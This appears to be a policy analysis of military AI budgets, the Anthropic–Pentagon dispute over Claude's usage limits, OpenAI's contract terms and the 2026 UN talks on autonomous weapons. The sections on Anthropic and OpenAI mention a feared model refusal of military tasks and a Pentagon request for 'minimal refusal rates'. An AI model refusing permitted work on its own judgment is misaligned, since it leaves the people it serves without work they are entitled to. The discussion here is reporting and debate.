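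Purchase notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) are more informative. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 AI contracts among roughly 66,000 purchase records, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Secret purchases would make the true figure higher, but suppliers have reason to describe ordinary software as AI, which would inflate the count.

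Researchers from the same centre have since studied thousands of PLA requests dating from 2022 onwards. According to Hiebert, they found that the PLA was prototyping AI to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles, track ships, respond to cyberattacks, and "identify and strike targets on land, at sea, and in space". These requests are good evidence of what Chinese officers want but weaker evidence of what the PLA has, because a prototype may fail or never reach the troops. Chinese state television's videos of armed robot dogs are even weaker evidence, since they also serve as propaganda.

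### Ukraine

Ukraine runs much of its drone innovation through Brave1, a state platform that began in 2023. It gives grants to defence start-ups and operates an online marketplace where military units can order equipment. Units earn points for video-confirmed strikes and can exchange the points for drones. The points system directs money quickly towards weapons that work at the front, though it rewards hits more than careful target selection.

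In 2025 Ukraine's Defence Ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones for more than 100 billion hryvnias (roughly $2.5 billion), or about $550 per drone. The total includes drones with and without AI. Deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko has said that autonomy is only "partially implemented" in some devices, according to Vision of Humanity.

In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. Each kit costs about $1,500, nearly three times as much as an average Ukrainian first-person-view drone. Adding one would therefore nearly quadruple the cost of a drone, but some Ukrainian companies sell simpler modules for much less.

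Foreign governments pay for a large share of Ukraine's drones. Britain budgeted £350 million in 2025 to increase its deliveries to 100,000 drones. That September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised €6 billion for a "drone alliance" with Ukraine, from a loan to be repaid with the proceeds of frozen Russian assets. Denmark and others pay Ukrainian factories directly, which puts to work spare capacity that Ukraine cannot afford to use. The US Senate appropriators' bill includes $750 million in security assistance for Ukraine, but the money is not specifically for drones.

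Adding these sums to Ukraine's own budget could count some drones twice, because donors may be paying for drones that Ukraine had already planned to buy.

### India

India set up a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency in 2019. The Defence Ministry earmarked one billion rupees a year for the agency's projects, and the army, navy and air force were each to set aside the same amount. The total, four billion rupees a year, was about $50 million at the exchange rates of the time. The same amount would be around 0.05 percent of India's 2026–27 defence budget of about 7.8 trillion rupees. This figure probably leaves out some AI spending within larger weapons programmes.

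India spends far more on drones. In October 2024 it agreed to buy 31 MQ-9B drones from the American company General Atomics for about $3.5 billion, roughly 70 years' worth of those AI funds. Crews on the ground fly the MQ-9B, so the purchase shows that India wants long-range surveillance and strikes, but not necessarily autonomous weapons.

India and Pakistan both used drones heavily in their four-day conflict in May 2025. Afterwards, an Indian drone industry group estimated that the government could spend up to $470 million on drones over the next one to two years, about three times the previous rate. This is an industry estimate, not a government budget, and the group's members stood to benefit from the spending.

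In October 2024 India's armed forces published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI. It asks developers and evaluators to consider reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. These tests are useful, but the framework is guidance, not law. A weapon could also score well on all five and still choose its own targets.

### Which figures can be compared

| Country | Period | Amount | What it includes | Status and source |
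|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | Request; Defense Daily |
| United States | 2027 | $54.6 billion | DAWG: drones, autonomy, training and maintenance | Request; Breaking Defense |
| United States | 2027 | $29.5 billion | Artificial Intelligence Arsenal | Request; Congressional Research Service |
| China | About 2020 | More than $1.6 billion a year | Military AI purchases | Outside estimate; Georgetown researchers |
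| Ukraine | 2025 | About $2.5 billion | First-person-view drones, with or without AI | Purchase plan; Defence Ministry |
| India | From about 2019 | About $50 million a year | AI projects | Earmarked funds; Defence Ministry |
| India | 2024 | About $3.5 billion | 31 remotely piloted aircraft | Signed contract; Indian government |

The Chinese figure and India's AI funds are the most comparable, because both cover AI and exclude ordinary drones. They suggest that China was spending about 30 times as much as India, though the Chinese figure is an estimate of actual purchases and the Indian figure is an official allocation. The closest American equivalent is the $1.8 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI in its 2025 budget. By this narrow measure, China and the United States were spending similar amounts before the large American request for 2027.

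The table's American figure is a request for drones in 2027, while its Chinese figure is an estimate of AI purchases several years earlier. The two figures therefore don't show that the United States spends more than 30 times as much as China.

Dollar figures also understate Ukraine's strength. One Indian MQ-9B costs more than $110 million including support and equipment, enough to buy about 200,000 Ukrainian first-person-view drones. The two do different jobs, but 200,000 small drones may do more damage on a front line than one large aircraft.

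### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon depends on private companies for its most capable AI models. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including combat, intelligence and logistics, according to documents obtained by Biddle (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

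Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

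Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them and the necessary safeguards didn't exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on reliability. His position is much more permissive than the ICRC's, because he did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, while the ICRC would ban weapons that target people even if they worked perfectly.

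Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote the same day that the military did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who should set the limits than about immediate plans. But the Pentagon's directive allows weapons that need no human input after activation, so "any lawful use" could have included them.

Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days. According to reports cited by Hiebert, American forces relied on Claude in operations against Iran hours after Hegseth first announced the ban, because it had become an important part of Maven.

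Anthropic's court challenges have had mixed results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

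That ruling was about whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. It did not establish that Claude could guide a weapon safely. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would.

Both sides have a serious argument. A commander needs to know that software will not stop working halfway through an operation, and AI companies are not elected to decide how an army fights. But a developer may know better than its customer where its model fails, and manufacturers normally say what their products cannot safely do. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose other suppliers. The designation went further by barring Claude from defence contractors' work for the department. The majority justified this by citing the risk of having Claude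 in contractors' systems too.

The Pentagon could still get models from other companies after the refusal. By May, eight had agreed to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026). They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, a day after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a ban on using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. OpenAI also told the government it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

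The contract is weaker than that red line. It allows any lawful use of the system and bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each target, so this clause may prohibit very little.

OpenAI relies more on where its models run. It keeps them in data centres, an arrangement it calls cloud-only, and does not install them on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a good argument in the case of a drone that has lost its radio link, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, because it could not reach a data centre.

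The argument is weaker for a weapon with a working link. A model in a data centre could examine a drone's video, choose a truck and send back its coordinates without a person selecting the target. OpenAI would have to detect this to prevent it. The company controls its safety software and has security-cleared staff on the project, which gives it a better chance of detection than a usage policy alone. But those staff would need to see enough of a classified operation to recognise what the model was doing.

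The Pentagon also proposed wording that asked for "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not include it.

### Whether this is an arms race

In their August appeal, quoted by Gulf News, Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway". Common Dreams called it a global arms race. Rising budgets alone do not show such a race, because countries can buy the same weapons for unrelated reasons.

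The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson gave a useful definition in his mathematical work on arms races. He described the change in a state's armaments as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

where x is the state's own level of armament and y is its rival's. The number k measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival, a measures how much the cost of its existing weapons holds it back, and g covers all its other reasons to arm. A second equation describes the rival. In an arms race, k is above zero for both states. If both are buying drones only because they have watched the war in Ukraine, their spending may rise together even though k is zero.

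Nobody can calculate k from the figures above because they cover different things in different years. The reasons governments give and the timing of their decisions are the best evidence available.

There is good evidence that the United States is reacting to China. When the Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023, it presented the programme as a way to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first, ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea, among the threats its spending reflects. But it also cites technological changes in warfare. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the 2027 request, pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. The United States therefore seems to be increasing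 its spending partly in response to China and partly because of what it has learned from other countries' wars.

China also watches the United States, which its 2019 white paper accused of using technological innovation to pursue absolute military superiority. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Zhou Bo, a retired PLA colonel, described the two countries as the dominant AI powers at an event in Beijing on 30 June. The Georgetown researchers suggested that China's leaders want AI partly because they distrust their own generals, many of whom Xi has purged.

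China's defence budget rose by about 7 percent in 2026, much as in previous years. This steady growth does not rule out a response to American plans, because Beijing set the budget in March, before the Pentagon published its request, and a shift towards AI within the budget would not change the total. The evidence suggests that the two countries are in a competition with some features of an arms race.

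Russia and Ukraine respond to each other much more directly. Jamming led both armies to adopt terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables, and Russian attack drones led Ukraine to build interceptors. Ukraine would need these weapons whatever China or India spent.

India is reacting mainly to its neighbours. It has fought Pakistan, which uses Turkish and Chinese drones, and it disputes its border with China. After the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, India looked for ways to make more drone parts at home, partly to depend less on Chinese components.

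## The treaty talks after the appeal

After the August appeal, states had three more chances in 2026 to move towards a treaty: the expert group's last session, the General Assembly's autumn debate on disarmament, and the Review Conference in November. A large majority of states wanted to negotiate binding rules, but the CCW works by consensus, so they needed Russia and the United States to agree.

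### How one state can block a decision

A body that works by consensus doesn't vote. The chair proposes a decision and asks whether anyone objects, and if no delegation does, the decision passes. If one objects, the chair has to revise the text until that delegation withdraws its objection, or drop the decision. A government can therefore "join consensus" on a decision it dislikes by not objecting.

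The rule applies to small decisions as well as large ones, so a delegation can object to the agenda or to a single verb. Even without deliberate obstruction, agreement among 128 members is hard to reach. If each independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28 percent.

Requiring consensus also gives an advantage to the states that mind failure least. The GGE's mandate ended in 2026, and without a new one the official talks would have stopped. Supporters of a treaty had the most to lose from that, but Russia had something to lose too. In September its delegate called the CCW the best possible platform for the subject and said that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to a UN transcript. The majority could therefore have threatened to move the talks.

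The best argument for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks, so any rule they accept has a fair chance of affecting real weapons. However, they have accepted few such rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly too harsh, because in 2003 the members adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, though it did not ban or restrict any weapon.

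### The talks from 2014 to 2025

States began informal discussions in 2014, and the Fifth Review Conference set up the GGE in 2016. The first big test was the Sixth Review Conference in 2021. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that conference had little to build on because objections from a few delegations, particularly India's and Cuba's, had forced the group's chair to turn a draft report into a summary in his own name. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the countries that opposed a ban at the conference. In 2023 states gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). By September 2025, 42 countries considered the group's draft good enough to start negotiating from. A year later the number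 had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

In November 2025, 44 states, including France and Germany, signed a working paper making the same case (United Nations, 2025). The joint statement behind it referred to negotiating "an instrument", which might or might not be binding. Support for negotiations was therefore broader than support for a treaty, and this difference mattered a great deal a year later.

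### The September agreement

On the last evening of the GGE's final session, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, suspended the public meeting, asked delegations to "stop the clock" and told them to meet in another room at 7.30 pm. They adopted the report by consensus that night. The official date is Friday 4 September, but The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on Saturday.

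On 26 September the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had made many changes to the text over about 15 hours. They cut the wording on predictability, reliability and ethics in a closed session without cameras or civil society observers. The newspaper's sources were three people familiar with the negotiations and documents it had reviewed, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), the two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up. One participant called the process death by a thousand paper cuts.

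The public record supports much of the newspaper's account. Human Rights Watch had already listed most of the missing terms. A few days after the session, Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations", which the delegate did not name, had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". The claims about the number of lawyers and the pace of the edits rely on the newspaper's anonymous sources.

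IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relayed a claim that the United States and Russia had removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Taken literally, this requirement would have prohibited nearly every autonomous weapon. The deleted provision was probably narrower, perhaps requiring people to check a list of targets or target types before launch.

The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) that several of the deleted safeguards resemble provisions in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. This is less contradictory than it looks, because the Pentagon can rewrite its directive whenever it likes, as it was doing in September, whereas wording agreed in Geneva might have ended up in a treaty.

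Supporters and opponents of a treaty accepted the report for opposite reasons. Austria said the report must now serve as the basis for negotiations and that "another deliberative mandate" would not resolve the remaining disputes. Türkiye agreed to the report only after stating for the record that the group's efforts should not lead to or form the basis of a binding treaty, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia welcomed the report, then repeated that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

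### The October vote

The General Assembly, unlike the CCW, decides by majority. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on CCW members to move on to negotiating an instrument on LAWS. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents.

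A resolution of this kind is a recommendation, so states don't have to follow it. The vote count was also no breakthrough, since the same committee had approved the first resolution on the subject by 164 votes to five in 2023. The important change was in the American position. The United States voted for that first resolution, but by 2025 it was opposing resolutions on military AI alongside Russia, as Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported.

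The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye all resisted binding rules in Geneva three weeks later, according to EU diplomats, though none of them had voted against the resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a better measure, counting supporters halfway through the Review Conference. The campaign has an interest in a high number, but the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo also put it at nearly 100.

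### Four proposals for the next mandate

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the quickest path to a treaty. Løvold (2026) reported in October, in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, that they had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due by the end. They argued that states should settle the remaining disputes during the negotiations instead of revisiting them all first. The proposal did not specify what the protocol would prohibit.

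Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, was due to chair the conference committee on the subject. On 23 October he proposed a slower version, with 15 negotiating days a year and a draft protocol in 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The United States proposed a non-binding text in a paper of 4 November. Under the proposal, the group would finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next Review Conference in 2031. The United States argued that states could revise such a text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

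The argument about speed is fair, since a protocol takes effect only after 20 states have accepted it and amending one takes years. But five years is a long time to spend writing guidelines that any government could ignore, and a government that prefers flexible rules can already publish its own.

Some European governments sought a compromise. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico's coverage, reported that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Both positions were weaker than what the seven states wanted, though neither contradicts the working paper that France and Germany had joined in 2025. The United Kingdom had asked in September for a mandate that could "command broad support", which in a consensus body means one that opponents of a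 treaty can accept. Two EU diplomats counted the British among those resisting binding rules.

The table compares the three written proposals with the mandate that states adopted.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
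| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### The conference without an agenda

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November under a Swiss president, Ambassador Julien Thöni. Russia held it up on the first day by objecting to the agenda and disputing the rights of observers, meaning organisations and states that attend without being members of the treaty. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported the dispute that afternoon. According to Politico, Russia kept out observers including the European Union, and delegates continued the talks informally to get round its veto.

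States recorded in the final document that they had adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure. They also failed to agree on the opening part of their final declaration and could not formally review how the convention was working, which is the purpose of a Review Conference. The document does not identify who objected. The claim that Russia was responsible therefore rests on press reports and campaigners' accounts, but these agree, and some come from reporters who were following the talks separately.

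The most detailed account of the drafting is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group that has criticised opponents of negotiations, so his account needs to be read with some care. He describes how the mandate changed.

| When | What the group would do | What it would produce |
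|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2.00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions" |
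| Saturday, 3.30 | Elaborate | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the important words in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The "framework protocol" puzzled many of them, because the CCW is already a framework to which states add protocols. One of Friday night's versions closely resembled the French hybrid, so delegates did consider that middle course.

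Around two in the morning, delegates dropped the commitment to a protocol, so the text no longer promised a treaty. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorized negotiations of any kind. Delegates in the corridors suspected a tactic, since a diplomat who claims to need the capital's approval is hard to persuade at three in the morning, even if the claim is false.

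A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4.30 on Saturday morning. 日本時事新聞 gives the closing date as 20 November, the last scheduled day.

The official documents confirm the first and last steps in Løvold's account. Schialer's draft proposed a protocol by 2028, and the adopted mandate does not contain the word "negotiate". The steps in between took place in private.

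### What states agreed

The new mandate gives the GGE two years to draw up an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to LAWS and ways to implement them. The group must also consider whether states need to codify the law or develop it further.

The group will meet for ten days a year. Its 2027 sessions will run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will brief the CCW's members at their annual meeting on 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group will deliver its report in 2028. The report must include a recommendation on the instrument's legal status, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

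The decision mentions a binding protocol, but only as something for the group to consider. This contradicts Politico, which reported that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, according to Stanciuc. The attempt to get a negotiating mandate collapsed, but the conference ended with an agreed programme of work, so Bot Mutiny's word "collapse" is too strong for the talks as a whole.

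States have moved forward a little since 2023. The group's task under the old mandate was to produce elements that an instrument might contain, and it must now produce the instrument itself. The conference also endorsed the September report as the starting point. But a binding protocol would still need consensus three times: when the group agrees on its text, when it recommends a legal status, and when the CCW's members decide whether to adopt it. Russia or the United States could block it at any of these points. If either does so in 2028, the next Review Conference would not be due until 2031.

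### Progress or failure

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the release beside Swissinfo's much less enthusiastic report. Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief also saw progress and an open path to a treaty. They had good reason to present the outcome that way, because Switzerland had chaired the conference and the UN's disarmament office has to make the next two years productive.

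The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and regretted that states had not agreed a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. It was encouraged, however, by the strong signal sent by the overwhelming majority in favour of negotiations. Campaigners were harsher. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described it as watered down because of opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

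The conference failed by the standard of the August appeal, because states did not launch the negotiations on a legally binding instrument that Guterres and Spoljaric had asked for. The Swiss release accurately describes a mandate to begin drafting, but a reader could easily take an instrument "aimed at regulating" these weapons to mean a treaty.

Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought" overstates the American result. The United States wanted a five-year mandate and a text that would definitely be non-binding, but the mandate adopted lasts two years and leaves open whether the text will be binding. Russia came closer to its aims. Its delegate had asked in September for a new mandate under which the group would remain a forum for discussion. States adopted something close to that, except that the group now has to write a text.

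Whether two more years can produce a treaty depends on either government changing its mind, and neither has given any sign that it will. Austria's warning about another deliberative mandate still looks right. Drafting might narrow the technical disputes over words such as "control", but it cannot overcome a government's opposition to new obligations.

### Routes around the consensus rule

Supporters of a treaty have three routes besides the CCW talks. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* says none of the alternatives "offers much certainty", which is fair, though they are uncertain in different ways.

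The least known route starts within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a negotiating conference if a majority of members agree. Stop Killer Robots pointed out in August that this takes 65 members, and 66 had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. But under the same article, states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted in 1980 without a vote. Opponents could argue that the protocol therefore needs consensus too, which might prevent its adoption even after negotiations had started.

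The General Assembly can start treaty negotiations and adopt the resulting treaty by majority vote, but it can't make states join. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three. Russia and China abstained, and the United States never ratified it. In 2017 a conference set up by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

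The third route is a treaty among willing states, outside the UN if necessary. The two best-known examples followed disappointments in the CCW. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons, so Canada invited governments to write a ban of their own, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. In 2006 CCW members failed to agree on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and Norway then began a similar process. It led to a 2008 ban that now has more than 110 members. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

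The landmine ban nevertheless had large effects. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Landmine Monitor, a research project linked to the campaign for the ban, recorded more than 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Clearance programmes and the end of several wars also contributed to the decline. The bans also changed the behaviour of some outsiders. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped production in 2016, citing falling orders and a political climate that made sales hard to approve.

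Those effects weakened where states felt threatened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. Ukraine, a member of the treaty, has tried to suspend its obligations. Annual casualties had risen above 6,000 again by 2024.

A treaty on autonomous weapons joined only by willing states would probably achieve less than the landmine ban did, at least at first. Many governments that joined the landmine ban had mines to destroy, while few of the leading supporters of this treaty are known to have drones that choose their own targets. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but to tell whether a drone is autonomous, they would have to examine software that its owner could change the next day. Such a treaty also would not have protected the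 three people who died in Zaporizhzhia, because Russia would not have joined it.

Members of such a treaty could still ban weapons that target people, which the CCW text does not do, and refuse to sell parts or software for them. NATO members that joined would have to ask what their allies' drones do before fighting alongside them, which might put some pressure on Washington. The treaty would also be in place before most armies have bought these weapons, and governments give up a weapon more easily if they have never relied on it.

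The Japanese newspaper makes the strongest case against leaving the CCW. If Russia, China, North Korea and the United States stay outside a new treaty, it would bind only countries such as Japan and leave their neighbours' weapons unregulated. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Japan's government asked for "effective rules", not legally binding provisions. But after 12 years, the CCW has not bound those neighbours either. Supporters could use the GGE until 2028 while preparing a treaty elsewhere. Russia dislikes the idea of other forums, so a credible plan for one might also improve what the CCW can agree.

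### What the United States and China said in Shenzhen

In separate talks in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the leaders of the two largest military powers, discussed AI. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and in China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

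An understanding between the United States and China could matter more than a treaty that neither joins, but as it stands it would restrict very little. A person could be "involved" by approving each target or only by switching the weapon on. Neither the Pentagon's directive nor China's proposal in the CCW requires a person to approve each target, so both armies could keep this promise and still use drones that choose whom to attack.
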